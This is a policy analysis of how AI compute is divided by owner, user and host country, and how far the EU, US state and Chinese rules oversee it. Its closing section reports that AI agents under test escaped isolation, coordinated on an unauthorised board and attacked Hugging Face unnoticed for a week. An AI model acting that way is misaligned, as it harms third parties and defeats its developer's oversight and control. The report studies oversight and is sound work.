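The ownership shares for the end of 2025 seem to be the latest available, since the researchers left out the first quarter of 2026 because its data were not yet final. According to Epoch AI, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e, or 40% of all the capacity Google owned at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity vendors sell each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew by a similar factor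 in 2026, it would reach about 50 million H100e by the end of the year. The shares in the table may have shifted by then, and Google's could be higher.

### Where the count can go wrong

The largest adjustment is for chips that buyers have not yet switched on. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that builds the chips into servers. The servers then have to reach a data centre, where technicians install and connect them. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if this delay is one quarter, but only 12 million if it is two.

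Because the stock of chips tripled in 2025, a three-month difference in the assumed installation delay changes the count a lot. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it was putting some chips into service within weeks. A delay of one quarter therefore seems more likely than two for the best-organised companies, although the time chips spend with server manufacturers adds to this.

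Much of this error cancels out in a calculation of shares, because if all owners wait equally long to install their chips, their totals fall by a similar proportion. But an owner that bought heavily in the last few months will have more chips still in boxes than one that bought steadily. xAI's estimate is already based mainly on running capacity, so the table compares its working chips with other companies' purchases, which makes its share look slightly too small.

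The total excludes unsold chips. Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, equal to about 30% of a quarter's sales. Most of this stock will presumably enter the count when customers take delivery.

Retired chips have the opposite effect, because the 20 million is a running total of sales since 2022 and still includes chips that have failed or gone out of use. Epoch AI assumes a chip probably lasts three to six years, so some of the oldest may already be gone. This can't matter much yet, because vendors sold about two-thirds of the total in 2025, but it will matter more if sales level off.

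The ownership figures leave out the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, although Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own. Epoch AI believes that the five vendors it covers account for the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI compute. Counting the missing chips would probably raise the hyperscalers' share a little, since hyperscalers own them.

The "Other" group is a bigger problem for measuring how much compute is under oversight. Neoclouds, of which there are dozens, may own most of the group's compute. Another part belongs to "sovereign AI", Nvidia's marketing term for projects that build up a country's own computing capacity. These projects made up 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Governments usually promote the projects, but companies own them. Many of those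 companies are neoclouds, so adding the two categories together would double-count some compute. Tesla, which says it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025, is one of the few members of the group with a public figure.

Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the organisations that own about one-sixth of the world's AI compute. It doesn't name them in its count, and nobody can check which laws apply to them without knowing who they are.

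The other weakness is that the whole method relies on what companies choose to disclose. After one sentence from Amazon, the researchers cut their estimate for its main AI chip by 44%. That was about 700,000 H100e, or less than 4% of the world total, and the mistake with Oracle's chips came to 5%. So corrections have changed the total fairly little, while the figure for a single chip maker or owner can move by a third or more. If Nvidia stopped describing its customer groups, the researchers would lose the main check on how they divide its sales.

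### Counting known facilities instead

The alternative is to list data centres and add up the chips inside them, which gives details about individual clusters that a count based on sales can't. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues used this method in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and their dataset, which covers clusters of AI chips around the world, is now part of Epoch's collection. An entry may give a cluster's location, owner, users, chip type and power capacity, along with the public statements that support them. The entry for one phase of the Stargate site in Abilene, for example, lists Oracle as the owner and Microsoft and OpenAI as users.

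Some entries describe working machines with a known number of chips. Others describe plans, and the compilers often had to guess their chip counts from the announced power supply. The compilers marked one entry, a rumour about a $200 billion Meta campus, as "Unlikely". Anyone adding up the dataset has to remove entries like this one first.

The dataset's main limitation is that it includes only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, a caveat from Epoch that the technology website Tech Jacks Solutions repeated in June 2026. Coverage is also uneven. Federal Reserve researchers (2026) treat the dataset's Chinese figures as lower bounds because little information about Chinese computing infrastructure is public.

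The dataset is a risky basis for estimating how the world's AI computing capacity is divided, because it covers only the 10% to 20% in clusters that somebody announced or discovered. According to Epoch AI, private companies held 80% of the capacity in the dataset in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. The rise is so large that their share of world capacity has almost certainly grown, but the capacity outside the dataset could be divided quite differently.

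Epoch's separate list of large data centres covers more, an estimated 46% of deployed capacity. Its researchers use satellite images and permits as well as company statements, so they can also use the list to check the sales-based figures. They estimate that Oracle's Abilene site had about 250,000 H100e by September 2025. Oracle's assumed share of Nvidia's sales implies that it bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first nine months of that year. If both figures are right, about half of Oracle's new chips went to Abilene, which is plausible because it is Oracle's largest site and was built for its largest cloud customer.

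Epoch AI added a third kind of count in October 2026, based on customs records and domestic production. By this count, about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China, roughly double Chinese companies' share in the table. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the customs count is based on where chips go rather than who owns them, and it probably covers a longer period. Still, a gap of that size is a reason not to treat the table's 5% as precise.

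The sales-based count is the better starting point for estimating a share of the world's compute because it covers nearly all AI chips, including those in buildings that no researcher has found. Facility lists are more useful for checking a particular owner, but they leave out chips at unknown sites, so researchers have to estimate those to get an owner's total. The early Trainium2 estimate was wrong because of the researchers' assumptions about how many chips Amazon had outside its two known sites. Their figure of about 1 million chips at those two sites was compatible with Amazon's later total of 1.4 million.

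## Owning, using and hosting compute

Controlling compute can mean owning the chips, operating the data centre, deciding what the chips work on, or having legal authority over their location. Google fills the first three roles for much of its hardware. Elsewhere, different parties fill these roles, so accurate counts of who controls the world's compute can differ depending on which kind of control they measure.

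### What each kind of control allows

The owner has legal title to the chips. The operator, often the same company, supplies power and cooling, replaces broken parts and connects the machines to the network. The user decides whether the chips train a model, answer customers' questions or pick advertisements. The host government makes the law where the building is.

| | Sell the chips | Switch them off | Inspect | Choose the workload | Seize |
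|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | Yes, within its contracts | The hardware | Only on chips it hasn't rented out | Can take chips back when a lease allows |
| Operator | No | Yes, physically | The hardware, power use and network traffic | No | No |
| User | No | Only its own jobs | Its own jobs | Yes | No |
| Host government | No | By legal order | If the law gives it the power | Can forbid some uses | If the law allows |

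The operator has the most immediate power, because its staff can disconnect a machine whatever the contract says, although the company may have to pay compensation afterwards. The operator also knows which customer has which machines. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites a proposal that operators should keep records for governments, check what AI companies claim about their use of compute and help enforce the rules. But even when an operator can see a customer's electricity use, usually only the user knows what is being trained.

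### How Epoch AI estimates who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts a rented chip under the developer that rents it, unlike the ownership totals in the previous section. The September 2026 estimates cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which Elon Musk's company SpaceX acquired). All five are American, and Epoch AI (2026) says it started with them partly because its researchers know the US industry best. A chip counts as used if the developer has it available for research, training or inference, even if it sits idle.

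OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company disclosed its electrical capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips from this capacity, the researchers need to know which chips OpenAI uses. They assume that the chips it added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, with a delay of about three months for installation.

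The conversion needs the power and speed of each type. A Hopper (the H100 generation) takes 1,275 watts as part of a server, and other computing equipment adds about 14%, which makes 1,453 watts. A Blackwell takes about 2,090 watts on the same basis and counts as 2.53 H100e. The model gives OpenAI roughly 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell at the end of 2025. The calculation is then

capacity of 1.48 Hoppers and 1 Blackwell = 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e

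power they need = 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 ≈ 4,240 watts

capacity per megawatt = 4.01 ÷ 0.00424 ≈ 945 H100e

OpenAI's total = 1,900 × 945 ≈ 1.8 million H100e

This shortcut leaves out the A100, an older chip that does less work per watt. The full model includes the A100 and has a slightly lower median of 1.74 million.

The biggest uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by 1.9 GW. Technology companies usually quote the power that their computing equipment draws, and Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on OpenAI having done the same. If OpenAI meant the whole facility, including cooling, its total could be just over 1 million H100e. The researchers also divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by the going price of chip time and got 1.64 million H100e, which is close to the estimate based on power. The two methods differed much more for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 from spending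 and 384,000 from power, though the ranges overlap.

The estimates for December 2025 were:

| Developer | Median (million H100e) | 90% range (million H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | Its own figures for power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | Google's chips, times an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
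| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | Meta's chips, times an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | The capacity of its two main sites |

The Anthropic figure relies on a memo in which OpenAI, its rival, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. This could be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, and it also uses many of Amazon's cheaper Trainium chips. The memo could also be wrong, so the estimate has a wide range.

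SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has published details of its two Colossus sites near Memphis, Tennessee. But the documentation for the same dataset puts its total at 635,000 H100e instead of 615,000. The difference is probably because the documentation includes a one-in-three chance that part of an extension had opened by the end of the year.

### Why DeepMind and Meta are the hardest to estimate

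Outsiders have a fair idea of how many chips Google and Meta own, but they know much less about how many go to each company's AI lab, since neither company publishes the split.

The DeepMind estimate starts with about 5 million H100e that Google owned, of which the model takes 3.42 million to be running. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. DeepMind has a claim on both halves, because businesses that pay to use its Gemini models are customers of Google Cloud. The researchers assume that DeepMind's models and research took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

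0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

46% of 3.42 million = about 1.57 million H100e

Only the half-and-half split between cloud and non-cloud use comes from Google. The other two percentages are informed guesses, and Epoch AI accepts that DeepMind's overall share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. SemiAnalysis estimated that training alone took about 40% of all Google's compute. This is hard to reconcile with that split, because it would leave little of the non-cloud half for search, advertising and the consumer version of Gemini.

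Meta's compute is similarly hard to divide between its AI lab and its other work. Meta had perhaps 1.72 million H100e running, and it used many of them for the large, very profitable transformers that choose which posts and advertisements people see. It said in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business, but it then spent heavily on hiring for its new AI lab and promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute". The researchers estimate the lab's share at 52%, with a range of 33% to 81% that they describe as "vibe-sy", and add about 91,000 H100e for chips that Meta may have been renting.

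The ranking at the top of the table is therefore uncertain. OpenAI has the higher median, but DeepMind could easily have had more. Even with better data, somebody would still have to decide whether to count chips under Gemini or the advertising business when Google researchers use them to improve a method that serves both.

### Anthropic in SpaceX's data centre

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the entire capacity of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). That is about 280,000 H100e, or nearly half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX still owns the chips and sells access to them as a cloud service, Anthropic decides what runs on them, and the site is subject to Tennessee and US law. The deal moved all 280,000 H100e from one frontier developer to a competitor in a count of compute by user, while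 a count by owner stayed the same.

Musk then wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the press release contained no such clause, and Euronews (2026) found no confirmation that the contract contained one. The software developer Simon Willison said that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm.

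The companies' regulatory filings show more clearly how quickly SpaceX could take the chips back. Under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), the price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. About a week later, Musk called the deal a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that. In October, Anthropic filed the terms of amended and larger agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculated that neither side could give notice before January 2027. One agreement could end in early April at the earliest, and the other at the end of May.

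SpaceX may own the chips and still have no contractual right to take them back for months. Its staff could presumably cut Anthropic off the same day, but that would probably breach the agreements unless they include a clause like the one Musk described. A government order could work faster than either route, if a law allowed one.

SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google, the largest owner of compute, for $920 million a month from October 2026. Google's usage is therefore the chips it owns, minus those it rents to others, plus those it rents from SpaceX.

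### Models that a cloud company serves

Many businesses use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic's through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Microsoft owns the chips that run OpenAI's models on its cloud. OpenAI can't move those chips to its own research, and Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI lacks operational control of them.

The dataset nevertheless counts the chips behind these sales in Anthropic's total but not in OpenAI's, because the two developers account for the sales differently. Anthropic pays for the compute and records all the revenue. These chips made up roughly 10% of its total in 2025. OpenAI didn't pay for Microsoft's chips and recorded only 20% of the revenue. Including those chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to about a quarter. Since April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of that revenue, which strengthens the commercial case for leaving the chips out.

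Counting these chips under the company that records the sale is reasonable in a study of the AI business but a poor guide to oversight, because the risk that someone will misuse a model doesn't depend on who records the sale. The developer knows how it trained the model and what the tests found, while the cloud company knows who the customer is and can close the account. A regulator that counted the chips under only one of these companies could miss useful information from the other.

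### How Google divides its chips

Taking the middle values of the DeepMind estimate, the 3.42 million H100e that Google had running at the end of 2025 divide roughly as follows:

| Use | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's research and Google's own consumer AI products | 0.97 |
| DeepMind's models for business customers of Google Cloud | 0.60 |
| Cloud customers' own work, including Anthropic's, and other companies' models | 1.11 |
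| Advertising, search and other internal work | 0.74 |

These amounts are much less certain than the decimals suggest. More importantly for oversight, some of the boundaries can move without any transaction. When Anthropic rents a data centre, it signs a contract, which investors may read about in a filing. If Google moved 200,000 H100e from advertising to training a new Gemini model, it would need no contract, and outsiders might never hear of it. The move would not change a count of compute by owner, and it would show up in a count by use only if Google reported it.

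### A data centre with several owners

In a joint venture, two or more companies set up a new company and own it together. Suppose a cloud company and an investment fund each own half of a venture with 100,000 H100e. The cloud company runs the site, and an AI developer rents all of the compute.

Crediting each parent with the whole site counts its 100,000 H100e twice, for a total of 200,000. Crediting each with half gives the correct total but may still mislead, since the fund may have no engineers and no say over customers. Listing the venture as a separate owner also keeps the total correct, but it removes the site from the cloud company's figures.

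The most useful record for oversight would list the venture as the owner, name its parents and separately note which of them can end the lease or disconnect the machines. The developer is still the user, and the host government still has authority over the site, however the shares are divided. The choice of rule therefore affects only the ownership figures, though it could change them considerably if many large sites have this structure.

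### Territory and headquarters

International law generally lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. A data centre in one country with an operator from another can therefore come under two governments. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how common this is by compiling a list of 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States and recording each operator's nationality.

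US companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment, which the researchers used as a stand-in for computing capacity. For projects that sources described as AI-related, the US share of investment was 56%. Another estimate puts 54% of the world's data-centre capacity inside the United States. Combining the two gives the share of the world's capacity over which the US government might claim authority:

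54% + (46% × 48%) = about 76%

The 76% figure is very uncertain. Data collection ended in late 2024, the sample includes unbuilt sites, and investment is only a rough guide to capacity. The researchers also think they missed many Chinese projects, which would make 76% too high. But they couldn't identify the operator for 36% of the investment, and they counted all of that as beyond US reach. Among projects with a known operator, US companies accounted for about 75% of the value. If the unknown projects followed the same pattern, the result would be about 89%.

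A claim to authority is also weaker than control. The United States and China both have laws that can make their companies hand over data stored abroad. An order to shut down a cluster in another country would go much further, and the host government might forbid the company to obey it. Richardson and colleagues expect the US would have to negotiate such claims with the host countries.

In a 2025 University of Oxford study, Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu looked at territory and nationality together. They examined nine public cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe, which have about 70% of the global market according to the abstract in *人工智能计算主权*, a Chinese summary of the paper. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that the researchers found 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. The 132 regions with AI chips were in only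 33 countries, and nine of those countries had chips suited to inference but not to training.

The United States had 26 of the AI regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. These counts don't measure how much AI compute each has, because the census counts every region once, whatever its size, and leaves out smaller cloud companies and private sites such as Meta's. The study better shows which governments have any large public AI cloud on their territory, and whose companies run it. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI regions on their territory that were run by a domestic company. The study also covered the nationality of the chip designers, and most of the chips were from Nvidia, a US company.

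*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) makes the same distinction for the whole supply chain. The University of Cambridge study divides the chain into 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity, and records which elements a country's companies supply and which it hosts. Swiss companies supply nine elements but Switzerland hosts only one, while Vietnam hosts four and its companies supply one. These counts of activities don't measure the number of chips in either country. Liu and Turobov also warn that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to show that a government has control.

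Some policy already treats ownership and location separately. According to Tech Policy Press, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four levels of sovereignty, each with its own standards for European ownership and for keeping infrastructure in Europe. An American company's data centre in Frankfurt could satisfy a government that worried only about location, but not one that wanted to be sure no foreign court could give orders to the operator.

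### Choosing a meaning for each purpose

Usage is the best basis for supervising AI development. The user decides to start a training run and can test the model, so it makes most sense to give the user the duties to test and report. A regulator who asked only the owner of Colossus 1 could learn that Anthropic had rented the chips, but probably not what it was training. However, data on usage is the weakest, and when a cloud company serves someone else's model, the regulator needs to question both the cloud company and the model's developer.

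Ownership is more useful for cutting off access. There are far fewer large owners than users, and an owner can refuse a new customer or end a lease. If the owner has hired another company to run the site, an order to cut off access has to reach that company too. A government shouldn't rely on the owner's goodwill in an emergency, because the owner may have promised not to withdraw the chips for several months, as the Colossus agreements show.

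The country where the chips are located matters most for inspection. Inspectors have to enter the building, count the chips and compare them with the records, and normally only the host government can insist on this. The government of the country where the company is headquartered can demand documents, but it generally needs the host's permission to send inspectors.

Totals calculated on these bases overlap. A data centre in Germany that an American company owns and a French developer rents could appear in all three countries' figures. Each figure might be correct for its own purpose, but adding them would count the same chips three times.

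## What counts as being subject to oversight

A regulator can know who owns a chip, who uses it and which country it is in, and still have no power over how it is used. Some organisations have only made public promises about AI, while others must report to an authority, let auditors in, or stop when an authority orders them to. Anyone estimating governed compute therefore has to state how much oversight is needed for compute to count as governed, and can do so using a five-level scale.

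| Level | What applies to the organisation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No duty specific to AI | A neocloud that only rents out chips |
| 1 | A public voluntary commitment | The White House accord of September 2026 |
| 2 | A legal duty to publish or report | California's SB 53 |
| 3 | A legal duty to accept outside audit or inspection | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 |
| 4 | An outside authority can stop the activity | The EU's power to withdraw a model |

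Only duties specific to AI count as oversight. Data centres must follow planning and electricity rules, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that cloud companies already have legal duties to protect personal data and report images of child abuse. Those laws apply whether or not a chip is training an AI model, so a company with no other duties stays at level 0.

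A duty counts from the day it applies, which can be more than a year after the law passes. An organisation with duties at several levels is assigned the highest. The scale measures legal duties, not safety, so a careful company at level 1 may run its models more safely than a careless one at level 3.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. They have to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses a systemic risk, which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, they also have to test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to an online copy of the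 Act (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *Article 93*).

The Commission's enforcement powers increase in steps. The European Commission's *Article 91* first lets it demand documents and information from a model's provider. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, the AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, can evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and ask for access to the model, including its source code. Finally, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows it to request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

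Article 101 of the Act allows fines for refusing a request. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion.

That puts the Act at level 4, although the Commission can't use these powers to halt a training run in Texas or switch off a data centre. It can take a model off the European market, but the developer could still use the same chips to serve customers in Brazil.

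### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and put most duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including revenue from affiliated companies.

A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, tell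 the state about serious incidents and send it regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers have 15 days to report an incident and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 omits the outside audits originally included in an unsuccessful earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. He has predicted that they could return under the next governor.

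New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that a new office in the state's financial regulator will be able to write detailed rules. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original version allowed $10 million and $30 million. It also used compute to decide which developers were "large", but the legislature later switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

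Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that requires independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise finds no audit duty in California or New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act requires a yearly audit from January 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must get access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

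This is a fairly mild version of level 3. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, but doesn't have to test independently whether the model is dangerous. No public official has to visit the data centre.

New York and Illinois also require a large developer to file a disclosure statement, naming its main owners and contacts, before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The developer only has to file the form and pay its share of the running costs, and the state doesn't approve the model. In Illinois the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company it could apply to. Filing therefore counts as level 2 rather than level 4, which is the level for a licence.

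A smaller developer that trains a frontier model also has to publish a basic report and disclose incidents. But the main penalty clauses in all three laws name only large developers, so the smaller developer is closer to level 1 than it appears from the wording.

### China's rules and Washington's voluntary accord

China's main binding rules for this purpose are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023. They have no compute threshold and apply to companies whose services generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can inspect services, make companies explain their training data, and suspend a service when a violation is serious or the company refuses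 to correct it.

Generative AI services offered to the public in China are therefore at level 4. But the measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese company could train a very large model for its own use without being subject to them. China has kept adding rules for particular services. The South China Morning Post reported new rules for humanlike chatbots, which took effect in July 2026.

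The United States had no binding federal equivalent as of 1 December 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The external audit might suggest level 3, but the accord counts as level 1 because it has no legal force and no penalties. Three of the five hyperscalers, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, did not sign.

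Federal testing is voluntary too. An executive order from June 2026 invites developers to hand over models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). A bill from Senator Mark Warner would make access compulsory and give the National Security Agency at least 21 days with each model. This would be a form of level 3, because the agency could examine a model but not block its release.

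Another federal bill could change where the state laws fall on the scale. The FRONTIER Act would require published safety plans, incident reports and outside verification nationwide, but its authors also planned for federal rules to replace the three state laws, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In November, one of them was reworking the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Meanwhile, a group of business leaders was urging Congress to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, which suggests that the government has no clear power to do so now.

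| Regime | Who and what triggers it | Main duties | Largest penalty | Start | Level in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Test, reduce risks, report, give access | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | 4, for models on the EU market |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties above $500 million revenue | Publish framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | 2 |
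| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As California, plus disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 | 0, then 2 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As New York, plus yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Filing January 2027; audits January 2028 | 0, then 2, then 3 |
| China's Interim Measures | Generative AI services for the public; no compute threshold | Security assessment, filing, inspection | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws | August 2023 | 4, for public services |
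| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | None | September 2026 | 1 |

### Rules for developers don't automatically cover chips

All these rules apply to models, services or the companies behind them rather than to chips themselves, so anyone calculating the governed share of computing power has to decide which chips a developer's duty covers.

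The American state laws cover only models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A model that predicts which advertisement someone will click on probably doesn't meet that definition, however many chips it needs. If Google's duties as a developer covered every chip it had running at the end of 2025, 3.42 million H100e would count as governed. If they covered only the chips used by DeepMind or to run its models, the total would be about 1.57 million, on Epoch AI's middle estimates.

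Even the lower figure is slightly too high, because DeepMind also trains models below the threshold. But a careful count would add back the chips that Google rents to Anthropic and count them as Anthropic's.

Cloud companies create a different problem because the state laws define a frontier developer as whoever trains the model or starts the training. OpenAI is responsible for a model it trains at Oracle's site in Abilene, and Oracle takes on no duty for that model by renting out the chips. Counting the site's compute by owner would put it at level 0 unless Oracle had duties of its own, while counting by user would put it at OpenAI's level. Microsoft is in a similar position when it runs OpenAI's models for its cloud customers.

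Heim and colleagues want to close this gap by having cloud companies secure the models on their machines, keep records of large customers, check their declarations and cut off those who break the rules. They think this is technically feasible without reading anybody's code. Billing records and basic hardware data can probably show whether a large job is training or inference and how much compute it has used, but they can't show which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. The proposal would also cover companies that supply their own AI labs, so that Google, for example, couldn't avoid it by calling DeepMind's usage internal.

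This seems to be the most natural way to extend oversight from developers to compute, but the paper acknowledges difficulties. Customers might disguise a training run or move to a country with looser rules. Foreign governments may not like American cloud companies keeping records on their citizens' work. The United States had begun to build such a system, starting with foreign customers, under the executive order on AI that President Trump later revoked.

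A reporting duty on the building wouldn't be enough either. Another of Warner's bills would require reports from every data centre with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, roughly what 20,000 H100s need before cooling. According to King & Spalding, the reports would cover electricity, water, backup power and land use, whether or not the site runs AI. A government would learn that the site exists, which is useful for counting chips, but not what anyone is training there, so the site would still be at level 0 on this scale.

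### Three difficult cases

If a defence ministry trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations in its own data centre, the data centre would be at level 0 almost anywhere. New York and Illinois apply their laws only to nongovernmental persons and organisations. California excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and its law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and China's Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public.

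The authority has to be outside the organisation that uses the compute. The ministry's commanders can switch off the machines whenever they like, but any organisation can stop its own work, and if that counted, all compute would be at level 4. A legislature or court with specific powers over military AI could qualify, though outsiders might find it hard to learn how those powers work in practice. A private contractor that trains the model for the ministry, however, may still have duties under state law.

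Suppose a Brazilian developer with revenue of $200 million rents 20,000 H100s in Texas for 60 days. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That is four times the EU threshold but less than half the American one, so none of the three state laws applies. If the developer sells the model in Europe, the EU's rules apply and the project reaches level 4. If it sells the model only in Brazil, none of the regimes in the table covers the project, even though the chips, the owner and the training run are the same.

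The compute's level can therefore depend on a business decision the developer makes after training. An annual count would have to use what was known on a fixed date, so some chips would be in the wrong category for part of the year.

The American government has more influence over who gets access to chips. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through overseas data centres. Such a rule can block a developer's access to the hardware, but it doesn't let the government supervise training by developers that are still allowed to use it.

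The hardest case is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Suppose a large developer publishes one, and 5,000 small companies each run it on 40 H100s. Together they use 200,000 chips, nearly as many as Colossus 1 has. The original developer had to publish a safety framework and a report on the model, and in Europe it may have had to accept an evaluation. The small companies didn't train the model, so the American state laws put no duties on them. Fine-tuning it wouldn't normally change that in California or New York, because the laws there cover only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations.

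The model was trained at level 2 or above, but the 200,000 chips that now run it are at level 0. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model, but that wouldn't delete the 5,000 copies. It would be a mistake to count these chips as governed because somebody once supervised the developer, since no duty applies to the companies that decide what the model does today.

### A supervised developer can still lose control

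In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that work through long tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

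The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Throughout that time, OpenAI had legal duties for its models under California law as a large frontier developer, and any reasonable count would have put the compute that ran the agents at level 2 or higher. Even so, OpenAI didn't know for at least a week what some of its models had done.

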